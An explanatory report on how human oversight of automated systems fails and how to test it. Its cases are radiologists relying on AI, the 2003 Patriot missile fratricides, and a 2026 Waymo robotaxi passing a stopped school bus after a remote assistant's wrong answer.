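Hospitals needn't wait for that trial, because checking for the problem costs little and missing it could have serious consequences. The accuracy of final judgements is a poor way to check. Suppose the reader in the example gets worse over two years, and would now be right in 70 cases on her own instead of 80. If the AI remains 90 percent accurate and she still corrects and keeps the same shares as before, her final accuracy falls only from 89 to about 87 percent. Her decline would become obvious only when the system was switched off or failed.

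A hospital that routinely records readers' judgements before they see the AI's output can measure the decline by comparing each reader's unaided accuracy from year to year. A hospital that shows the AI's output immediately can hold a session without AI every few months, using cases of similar difficulty each time. Trainees need these sessions most, because a resident who has always worked with AI has no earlier unaided score for comparison.

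### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) explains how manufacturers should test whether people can use a medical device safely. The manufacturer first identifies critical tasks, in which a mistake could cause serious harm. At least 15 people from each user group then perform these tasks with the final design under realistic conditions. Observers record mistakes and near misses, and interview the participants about the causes. The guidance sets no numerical pass mark, but the manufacturer has to show that it has reduced the remaining risks as far as practicable and that the benefits outweigh them.

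A test with fifteen people can reveal a confusing screen but cannot show that a mistake is rare. For image-reading software, the greater weakness is how the test defines a mistake. A radiologist who opens the right image, reads the AI's mark correctly and accepts it has operated the device as intended, even if the mark is wrong. A manufacturer could define rejecting a wrong mark as a critical task, but the guidance does not specifically recommend planting wrong marks in the test. The FDA also reviews studies that compare readers' accuracy with and without such software. In the example, such a study would show the rise in accuracy from 80 to 89 percent but could miss the six abandoned judgements.

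Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias.

Article 14 does not say how to measure that tendency or how much of it is acceptable. Awareness offers little protection. The clinicians who followed wrong advice about chest X-rays knew that the system was unreliable. A provider could comply more convincingly by running an FDA-style test with planted errors and publishing both shares than by using a training slide and an on-screen warning.

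Providers have some time to develop one. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

### Can good oversight be designed?

The European Union paper, which is not an official position of the European Data Protection Supervisor, the body that enforces data protection in EU institutions, gives reasons to doubt that any such rule will work. It lists assumptions that organisations make about oversight and argues that they are often false. These include the assumptions that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, that people and machines do better together, and that a human reviewer can make up for a defective system. The mammography experiment is one of its examples.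 The paper also warns that oversight can make flawed software appear to be under human control.

The same paper provides much of the reply, arguing that organisations can design oversight and test it like any other safeguard. Besides first judgements and planted errors, it recommends regular outside audits, a second reviewer for critical decisions, and training that exposes people to the system's failures. A second reviewer who doesn't see the first person's decision can't be influenced by a mistake in it. The paper also calls for standard measures of how well oversight performs.

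Some evidence supports this reply. Telling radiologists that the first reader was an AI led them to correct more of its mistakes, so a small design choice can change reliance. Pascal Baltzer, in an editorial on the 2023 experiment, proposed the more radical change of running AI in the background to sort cases. This would remove suggestions from the radiologist's screen, but the hospital would then have to test whether the AI sorts urgent cases correctly, because nobody would be checking the sorting while the radiologist reads.

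The reply is strongest in fields like radiology, where the correct answer usually becomes known. Assessors can score a mammogram reading against a biopsy, but no comparable test shows whether someone should have been given a job or a loan. In an EU study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, participants were no more inclined to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests first. Researchers could measure this because they knew which AI was biased, but an employer that buys such a system usually does not know whether it is biased.

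A good test score helps only if people can act on their judgement at work. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the formal power to override its classifications, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An adviser who recognised a wrong classification might therefore still have had to let it stand.

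## Patriot missile crews: authority on paper and in practice

Like the Polish advisers, the soldiers who operated the US Army's Patriot air-defence system had formal authority to reject their software's classifications. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide.

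A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station for its crew. Its software classifies each object on the radar by its speed, path and altitude, and by whether its equipment sends a coded reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

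### Two aircraft, two false missiles

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. local time. Its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry. Some such failures triggered no cockpit warning, so the crew did not know they needed to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF.

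The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, got no reply and fired, as the rules of engagement allowed. The check added little information, because the software had already used the missing reply to classify the object.

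The classification criteria were broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The crew had little other information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked the wider picture of the air traffic. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, though a power failure might have disabled the Tornado's reply in every mode.

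On paper, the Tornado had more protection, but that protection applied to aircraft, and the software had classified the Tornado as a missile. A battery commander told FlightGlobal (*Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*) that crews could not engage an unidentified aircraft in an air corridor even if its IFF was not working. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, said Patriot batteries had no assigned role against aircraft.

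The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the software fired by itself. The inquiry's summary says that the crew launched the missile but does not give the operating mode. Hawley implies that the mode was automatic, since he writes that a change of procedure after the accident let batteries remain in automatic mode.

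The change put the launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track on 2 April. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but he did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and because there was no ballistic missile to intercept, its missile homed in on the F/A-18.

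US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, gave a different account in the summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). CENTCOM said that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and that each one's report made the others more confident. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the inquiry also found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the summary gave no details.

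According to CENTCOM, the command centre wrongly decided to fire, but according to Hawley, nobody decided to fire. Hawley explains where the false track came from, which CENTCOM's summary does not, but he was writing 14 years later. If interference caused the tracks at both batteries, the agreement between them was much weaker evidence than it seemed to the people watching.

### Why the crews trusted the software

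The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, but not the particular threats in Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm. Hawley reports that the Army had cut both training and crew experience after the 1991 Gulf War, and that its own investigators later criticised the training as "rote drills".

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is more traffic and it is harder to tell friend from enemy. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. In 1991 crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for a person to direct each step, and the Army began to rely on it. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper. After the 2003 accidents, a member of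 the Army's investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

Most of what a crew saw would have supported its trust in the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft, or one per roughly 20,000 sorties. But the Defense Science Board counted only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas Patriot was defending. Patriot batteries fired at all nine and at the two friendly aircraft, so 2 of their 11 engagements (18 percent) were mistakes, though two cases are too few for a precise rate. These figures show how software that is almost always right about aircraft can often be wrong when it reports a missile, and a crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how often those missile reports are wrong.

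### Authority analysis, decision by decision

Authority analysis compares the power that people have on paper with what they can do in practice. It has four steps:

1. List the decisions involved in running and stopping the system, including those that come long before an emergency, such as the choice of mode.
2. For each decision, record who may make it, who has the information, who has working controls, who has the time and who answers for the result.
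3. Check the entries against evidence. Written orders show who may decide, but only an exercise or a log shows what that person could see and how long they had. Test the controls in the condition a failure would leave them in.
4. Flag every row where the entries name different parties.

In NuScale's control room, the row for adding water to a reactor's containment would probably need no flag, because one operator is allowed to do it and has the displays, the controls and at least half an hour.

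The third step matters because a power can exist on paper and take too long to use. Suppose a Patriot crew may ask headquarters about a suspicious track. The crew needs 10 seconds to notice the symbol, 15 to try IFF, 20 to pass the question through the neighbouring battery and 25 to get an answer. These invented times total 70 seconds, and the crew had about 60.

The table applies the method to the 2003 incidents. Its F/A-18 rows follow Hawley's account, and some entries, such as who knew the operating mode, are inferences.

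| Decision | Who may decide | Who has the information | Who has working controls | Who has the time | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change mode | Commanders | Specialists who know when the software fails | Battery crew | Commanders, before the battle | No individual |
| Accept the classification (Tornado) | Battery crew | Headquarters, for the wider air picture | Battery crew, without Mode 1 codes | Battery crew, for about a minute | Battery crew |
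| Engage (F/A-18) | Tactical director | Battery crews, for the mode; nobody, for the jet | The software, once a launcher is ready | The software | Tactical director |
| Hold fire (Tornado) | Battery crew | Headquarters, for the wider air picture | Battery crew | Battery crew, for about a minute | Battery crew |
| Stop the missile after launch (F/A-18) | Tactical director | Disputed | Operators who can abort it | Operators, until it hits | Tactical director |

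Every row needs a flag. The decision to engage the F/A-18 is the most serious case, because the tactical director gave an order within his authority and it had an effect he did not intend. Putting the launchers on standby was meant to add a check, but in automatic mode an order to make them ready became an order to fire. An organisation should therefore repeat the analysis whenever it changes a procedure, even if the change is a safety measure.

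Intervention can also fail when the right person has the authority and time to act. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18. According to the Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), a call of "Stop shooting at us" came over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. A realistic exercise might have revealed this problem, which would not have shown up on an organisation chart.

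### Responsible without being able to object

In the Tornado case, the battery crew could die if they held fire and the target was a missile, but they would kill a friendly aircrew if they fired and it was an aircraft. To choose well, they had to be able to question the classification of the target as a missile, and they lacked the information to do so. Holding fire would have meant going against their training, which was to trust the classification, with nothing on the screen to justify it.

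In the Tornado case, CENTCOM found no negligence and disciplined no one, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the evidence looked clear only in hindsight and he doubted that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had fired on the jet. A CENTCOM spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the recommendation was apparently not followed.

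Clearing the crews was reasonable, but it left no specific person accountable for the broad classification criteria, the missing codes or the use of automatic mode. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) notes that under the REAIM Blueprint for Action, a 2024 international declaration, humans must remain responsible for military AI. That principle does not settle which humans are responsible. If responsibility always falls on the person at the console, commanders and designers have less reason to fix the conditions in which that person has to decide.

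Having to answer for a launch may make a soldier take more care over it, but accountability improves a decision only if the person can decide differently. It would have made sense to hold the tactical director responsible for knowing which mode his batteries were in if the Army had trained him to check and his display had shown it. The crew that shot down the Tornado did not have an adequate air picture, so holding them responsible for that gap makes less sense.

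### Better training, slower rules or a different division of work

Training is the quickest thing to change. The Army's courses now include incidents like those of 2003 and teach crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley also wants long hands-on practice on hard cases. As of 2017, however, courses were not much longer, soldiers still moved on before they became proficient, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

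Hawley had also come to doubt that training could solve the problem, and wrote that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for supervisors of a nearly autonomous system. Practice with false alarms might have led the first crew to wait, but they would still have lacked the codes and air picture.

The Tornado case better supports slower engagement rules, since the inquiry thought a delay would probably have prevented the shootdown. After the second incident, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. This gave the decision to people with a wider view of the airspace. But ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a battery to ask permission, so the change closed one gap in the table but opened another. Hawley thought the change took Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule was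 never tested against one.

Patriot batteries intercepted eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and none did any damage. The coalition feared chemical warheads, and if even one missile had got through because a crew was waiting for permission, it might have killed far more than three people.

The Defense Science Board preferred to give operators more control, and called for new software, displays and training to support this. It concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not a war with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. Hawley likewise complained that automatic mode had few "decision leverage points", where an operator could influence what the system did next. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that military accidents often begin with how the armed forces buy and develop software, and uses the Patriot incidents as one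 of four cases.

Giving operators more control has limits too. Hawley accepts that people could not keep up with a large missile attack, and he thinks they are poor at supervising automation anyway. Letting the software fire at ballistic missiles and requiring a human decision for everything else would protect friendly aircraft only if the software classified threats correctly. When the F/A-18 was shot down, the software was tracking what it had classified as a ballistic missile, so this rule would have allowed it to fire.

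The most promising remedies therefore prevent a wrong classification or make it harmless before a crew has to judge it. The RAF inquiry called for narrower criteria based on the known threat. The commander who reviewed its findings also called for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted better data links, safe return corridors and repairs to Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, which had already performed poorly in exercises. An automatic mode in which making the system "ready" could not also cause it to fire would have helped in the second case. Errors will still get through, so crews also need training and, where the threat allows, time to wait.

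Wars that mix aircraft, missiles and drones make this harder. In March 2026, during an Iranian attack that included all of these, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es. All six aircrew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) named neither the weapon nor the cause, so the incident is not evidence about automation.

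### How military testers approach AI systems

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Patriot had operated for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control". Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined that requirement, and in practice it could mean little more than having "a warm body at the system's control station". "Appropriate levels" could be just as empty unless testers decide what they would have to observe to tell whether the requirement is met.

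The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational tests put typical troops in realistic conditions, so they can show whether a crew has authority but no time to use it. But Hawley complains that developers have little freedom to change the design by the time formal tests take place.

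The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists human-systems integration (fitting a system to the people who run it), calibrated trust (trust that matches the system's reliability) and human-machine teaming among the areas to cover in developmental testing, so that developers can avoid expensive rework. Measuring calibrated trust might have revealed the Patriot crews' overconfidence, but it would not have shown the missing codes or the order that launched a missile, because a soldier whose trust is well calibrated can still lack the means to correct the system.

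The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that remove operators or greatly reduce their role, and calls for repeated evaluation as the systems' capabilities grow. For such systems, the early rows of an authority table matter most. If nobody can hold fire in time, the commander who decides where and when to use the system makes the last human decision, so testers need to find out whether that commander knows enough about the system's limits to make that decision.

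Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, argue that military testing has focused on whether the technology works reliably rather than on how it fits with its operators. Helmer and colleagues want users involved throughout a system's life and human-factors methods adapted to AI that needs monitoring after deployment. The National Academies committee found little guidance on testing people and AI together at the limits of what the AI can handle. It also found in 2022 that the department had no system for periodically checking whether an AI still suited the conditions where troops used it. Patriot had a version of this problem without machine learning when its worldwide missile criteria were applied to Iraq.

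Outsiders know less about how soldiers respond to wrong advice than about how radiologists do, because public data on soldiers are scarce. The Defense Science Board's full report is secret, and it is hard to find a 2025 or 2026 experiment that gave military crews an AI decision aid and published its methods.

Testers could adapt the planted errors used with radiologists to an air-defence simulator. They would insert false missile tracks among real ones, cut the data link in some runs, and record who could have stopped each launch and whether anyone did. To test whether an accident like the F/A-18 one could happen again, they could leave the batteries in automatic mode with the launchers on standby, and ask the tactical director and each crew what will happen when the launchers are switched to ready.

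## The Austin school bus: a remote assistant's wrong answer

A driverless taxi's software can send a question to a person and act on the answer, whereas a Patriot crew had to judge a classification that its software had already made. On 12 January 2026, a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, sent such a question at a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas. The person gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus.

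Waymo classifies its system as Level 4. A Level 4 system does all the driving within certain areas or conditions and must be able to stop safely by itself, so nobody has to be ready to take over.

### What happened on East Oltorf Street

The NTSB reconstructed the event from video in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a westbound school bus had stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms were extended from the driver's side. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. The Waymo, with nobody inside, was approaching from the opposite direction.

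1. The Waymo stopped, and was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo's software sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed, in the lane to the Waymo's right.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

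Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none of them hit anyone.

The NTSB does not say why the agent answered "No", what the agent could see, or how long the exchange took. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB does not make that connection. The School Bus Fleet headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) also overstates the findings, because the NTSB has not yet determined a cause.

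The NTSB's account was still preliminary in September 2026. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January. The NTSB has added another Austin incident, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026).

### Advice and remote driving

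In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice, while in remote driving that person steers, brakes and accelerates. Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies questions about such work in February 2026, and their replies show how each distinguishes the two. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, compared its specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

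Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. The company says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its agents do not watch any car continuously. An agent answers one request, usually within seconds, and then returns to a pool to wait for the next. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Some of the work is more demanding. After a Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica on 23 January, an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

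Tesla lets its operators drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can take control when the car is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company wrote in its letter to Markey that nobody had used it outside training.

A remote assistant's advice can decide whether a car moves, even though advising sounds like a smaller responsibility than driving. A remote driver needs an almost instant picture, because a moving car can hit something while the picture is on its way. A remote assistant advising a stationary car can take longer to respond, but the advice has to be right.

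### The car was already safe

Drivers taking over from a Level 3 car have to act before harm occurs. In Austin, the car had already stopped, as the law required. If the agent had fallen asleep or the connection had failed, the car could have stayed there until the bus left, and the children would have remained protected. The agent could shorten the wait but could not make the stop any safer, and the wrong answer removed the protection the stop was already providing.

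The car might have driven off even without an answer. Waymo wrote to Markey that its software resolves most requests before an agent replies, and that it sometimes sends a request even when it can confidently proceed. In the autumn of 2025, a software fault had also made Waymos drive off from stopped school buses. The order of events strongly suggests that the "No" made the car go, but an assessor should check by replaying the recorded scene to the software once each with the answers "yes", "no" and "unsure", and once with no answer.

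Companies have good reasons to let people tell stopped cars to proceed. Without help, a car might wait for hours behind a parked school bus with its lights off. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo cars stopped and blocked other cars when traffic lights failed during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* adds that hundreds stalled and some blocked emergency vehicles.

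Waiting therefore has a downside, but how serious it is depends on where the car is. A car blocking a fire engine needs to move soon, while one waiting for children to board a bus can wait another minute. At the bus, the software should therefore require much better evidence before the car moves.

### One question, several meanings of "No"

The agent was asked in a single question whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. The question didn't specify what counted as a signal, so an agent might have considered only the lights and overlooked the stop arms. The table lists some things an agent could mean by "No".

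| What the agent means | What the car should do |
|---|---|
| "That is not a school bus." | Go, if nothing else requires it to stop |
| "It is a school bus, but its lights are off and its stop arms are folded." | Go, watching for children |
| "The lights look dark, although a stop arm is out." | Stay |
| "I can't see any signals from here." | Stay |

A bare "No" doesn't show which of these meanings the agent intended. It would be safer to ask both "Is this a school bus?" and "Are its red lights flashing or its stop arms out?" Each question should offer "can't tell" as an answer, and the car should stay put whenever an agent chooses it. The second question takes perhaps a few more seconds, but that delay does no harm while the bus is loading.

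The wording also leaves out the consequence of the answer. An agent who thinks she is labelling a picture may take less care than one who knows that "No" will send a car past a line of children. The screen could state the consequence beside the button, for example "No: the car will pass the bus". Testers would have to check that this makes agents more careful without making them refuse every request.

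### What the agent could see, and how fast she had to answer

Waymo's agents can view live video from the car's outside cameras, but they could still miss a signal in many ways. The NTSB describes the bus's lights as strobing, so a still picture or jerky video could show them between flashes. Cars in the lane beside the bus passed between it and the Waymo and could have briefly hidden the stop arms. An agent who also sees several drivers going past may conclude that the bus is not loading. These are possibilities to test, and nobody has shown that any of them caused the mistake.

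The agent also had not watched the car's approach. Like the operators of the automated plants Bainbridge described, a remote assistant has to decide before getting a feel for the situation. A short replay of the approach would help, because it might show the lights coming on and the arms swinging out.

Ordinary transmission delay is unlikely to explain the agent's wrong answer. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres. The stop arms were still out when the car moved, so a picture a fraction of a second old would also have shown them, unless they had only just come out. A frozen picture, or one several seconds old, could have misled the agent, but the NTSB has not published the connection data that would show whether this happened.

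Agents may also feel pressure to hurry. Waymo measures their performance by "correctness and handling time", and an agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification until they have retrained. The company has not published how it weighs speed against accuracy. There is little reason to time an agent's answer about a stopped school bus.

| Part of the exchange | Known | For a test to find out |
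|---|---|---|
| View | Clear daylight; agents can watch live video | Which cameras the agent saw, how clearly and for how long |
| Wording | The exact question | How often agents misread it |
| Choice of answers | The agent answered "No" | Whether "unsure" was available, and what the car would have done next |
| Time pressure | Waymo measures handling time | Whether agents make more mistakes when they hurry |
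| Check by the car | The car moved with the stop arms out | Whether the software compared the answer with its own sensor data |

### Whether the car checks the answer

All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office, argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. Waymo says more specifically that its software is designed to refuse a suggested path that is unsafe in current conditions, and that it tests this before every software release. In one of its videos, a car waits to follow a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it.

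A car can pass that test and still fail in a case like the one in Austin. The car can easily check an agent's path against its sensors, because a cyclist in the way makes the path visibly unsafe. "No active signals" describes the scene, and accepting it need not put anything in the car's path. The software might have braked well for a child who stepped out, while still passing the bus illegally. Stop arms protect children whom a driver cannot yet see, so collision avoidance is a poor substitute for obeying them.

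The software could instead compare the answer with what the car has already detected. If the car's cameras detected an extended stop arm five seconds earlier, the software should respond to a "No" by asking a second question or consulting a second agent, and keep the car in place meanwhile. An authority analysis should flag this exchange because Waymo gives the software the final decision, but the software depends on the agent for the deciding fact.

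Such a check has limits because the agent sees the street through the car's own cameras, so whatever blocks the agent's view can also block the software's. Suppose agents wrongly answer "No" 100 times, 50 times because they slip, perhaps by pressing the wrong button with the stop arm in plain view, and 50 times because something blocks the view. If the software catches 80 percent of the slips and none of the other mistakes, it misses 60 wrong answers (10 + 50). Someone who had tested the check only on slips would have expected it to miss 20.

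A second agent looking at the same blocked view would not help much either. A signal from the bus would be more independent. School Bus Fleet describes a HAAS Alert product that lets school buses warn approaching drivers through a transponder. A robotaxi could treat such a warning as a reason to stay stopped, whatever the agent answers.

### A set of test scenarios

A task analysis of the exchange between the car and the remote agent would identify the steps that testers could disrupt. The scenarios below cover the agent, the connection and the car, because testing only the agents would not reveal whether the car accepts whatever they tell it.

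| Scenario | How to stage it | The arrangement fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden lights | A van blocks the view of the lights and stop arms | The agent answers "No", or the car moves after "can't tell" |
| Delayed video | The agent sees the bus as it was ten seconds earlier, before its lights came on | Nothing warns the agent that the picture is old, or the car acts on the answer |
| Other cars passing | Several drivers pass the bus while the agent watches | Agents answer "No" more often than in the same scene without those cars |
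| Several requests at once | The queue fills up during the morning school run | Mistakes increase, or a car moves because nobody has answered |
| Wrong answer | A tester posing as an agent answers "No" with the stop arms in full view | The car moves |
| Signals off | A school bus is parked with its lights off and arms folded | The agent keeps the car waiting |

The last scenario prevents an agent from passing by always answering "yes". The wrong-answer scenario belongs on a closed track or in a simulator. For most of the others, a company could slip recorded scenes into agents' normal queues, as a hospital could do with old mammograms. Waymo already trains agents on recordings of real events. Remote assistance suits this method unusually well, because agents handle short, separate requests and can be kept from knowing which ones are recorded. The company would need to keep enough agents free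 for the real requests.

If agents answered questions about 300 recorded scenes with active signals and made no mistakes, their true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If 1,000 of those encounters led to a question about active signals, ten cars a week could drive past a loading bus at that error rate. Waymo would need either several thousand test answers to show that its agents do much better, or a check by the car that catches most of their mistakes.

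### Staffing, delay and training

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Roughly half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The other six companies use only agents in the United States. The table combines the companies' letters with figures they later gave Markey's staff. The delays cover one-way transmission and exclude the agent's thinking time.

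| Company | Transmission delay | Remote driving | Training, shifts or breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | No | 12-hour shifts |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | No | A 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | No | About 60 days of training |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No | Regular drug tests and a fatigue programme |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Up to 10 mph | About 7.5 hours of active work per shift |
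| Waymo | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | Certification for each type of request, renewed every six months |
| Zoox | At worst 333 ms | No | Extra training when the tools or service area change |

Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and note that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. The companies reply that their cars stay in control throughout and will stop safely if the connection fails. That is a good answer for a stationary car, but the total time from request to reply matters more than the connection delay, and Waymo describes its average only as "a matter of seconds".

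Whether one agent for every 43 cars is enough depends on how many cars need help at once. If every car sent one request an hour and each took 30 seconds to answer, 25 of the 70 agents would be busy on average. But if a power cut made 700 cars send requests at the same time, each agent would have ten to answer, and the last car would wait five minutes. The wait could be longer because Waymo assigns each request only to agents with the right certification. Lung and Carlson do not report whether a backlog of requests contributed to the San Francisco stalls.

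All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its software drives, since the software resolves most of them itself. It also argued that competitors could exploit the figures. The first argument is fair, but companies could still publish how often an agent's answer releases a stopped car and how often that answer is wrong. Those figures would be more useful and would reveal little about the software.

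Markey had also asked for every crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional replied that it had none. Waymo treated the information as confidential in its letter of 17 February. Two weeks later, the NTSB published the Austin exchange.

Markey's office criticises Waymo for letting its agents in the Philippines work without an American driving licence, and asks whether the agent in the Austin case held one. That agent was in Michigan, and Waymo requires its agents to hold a licence, so a foreign licence probably doesn't explain the mistake. How companies respond to mistakes may matter more. Waymo withdraws the agent's certification, while Aurora investigates how the error arose and may change the tools. If the wording of the question misled the agent in Austin, other agents would still see the same wording after she was retrained.

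### The recall and the rules

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, was investigating Waymo before the January incident. It opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo filed a recall of the software in 3,067 cars that December.

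In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its software had a feature to keep cars from obstructing buses. After an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other vehicles' movements, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and moved the car on. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. The filing does not mention remote assistance, so the January incident appears to have had the same result from a different cause. A correction to the software's own decisions would not stop a car from acting on a remote assistant's wrong answer.

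Austin ISD, the city's school district, counted 19 violations by Waymos in the autumn. Five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to assure it that updates were in place. By late January the count was 23, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). The district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and the company refused. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's safety chief as confident that the company's cars do better around school buses than human drivers.

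Five human drivers passed the same bus in January, so Waymo's record is worth comparing with theirs and other human drivers'. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, mentions a rough calculation that Waymo's is perhaps ten times worse. Settling this would require counting how many stopped buses each group meets as well as how many it passes. Koopman also asks when a company should suspend service after a failed correction, and notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars or avoided bus routes.

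In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 Waymos to find out whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the correction. The faulty version was in wide use for only about two months, and the period since then is much longer, so this does not prove the correction useless. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

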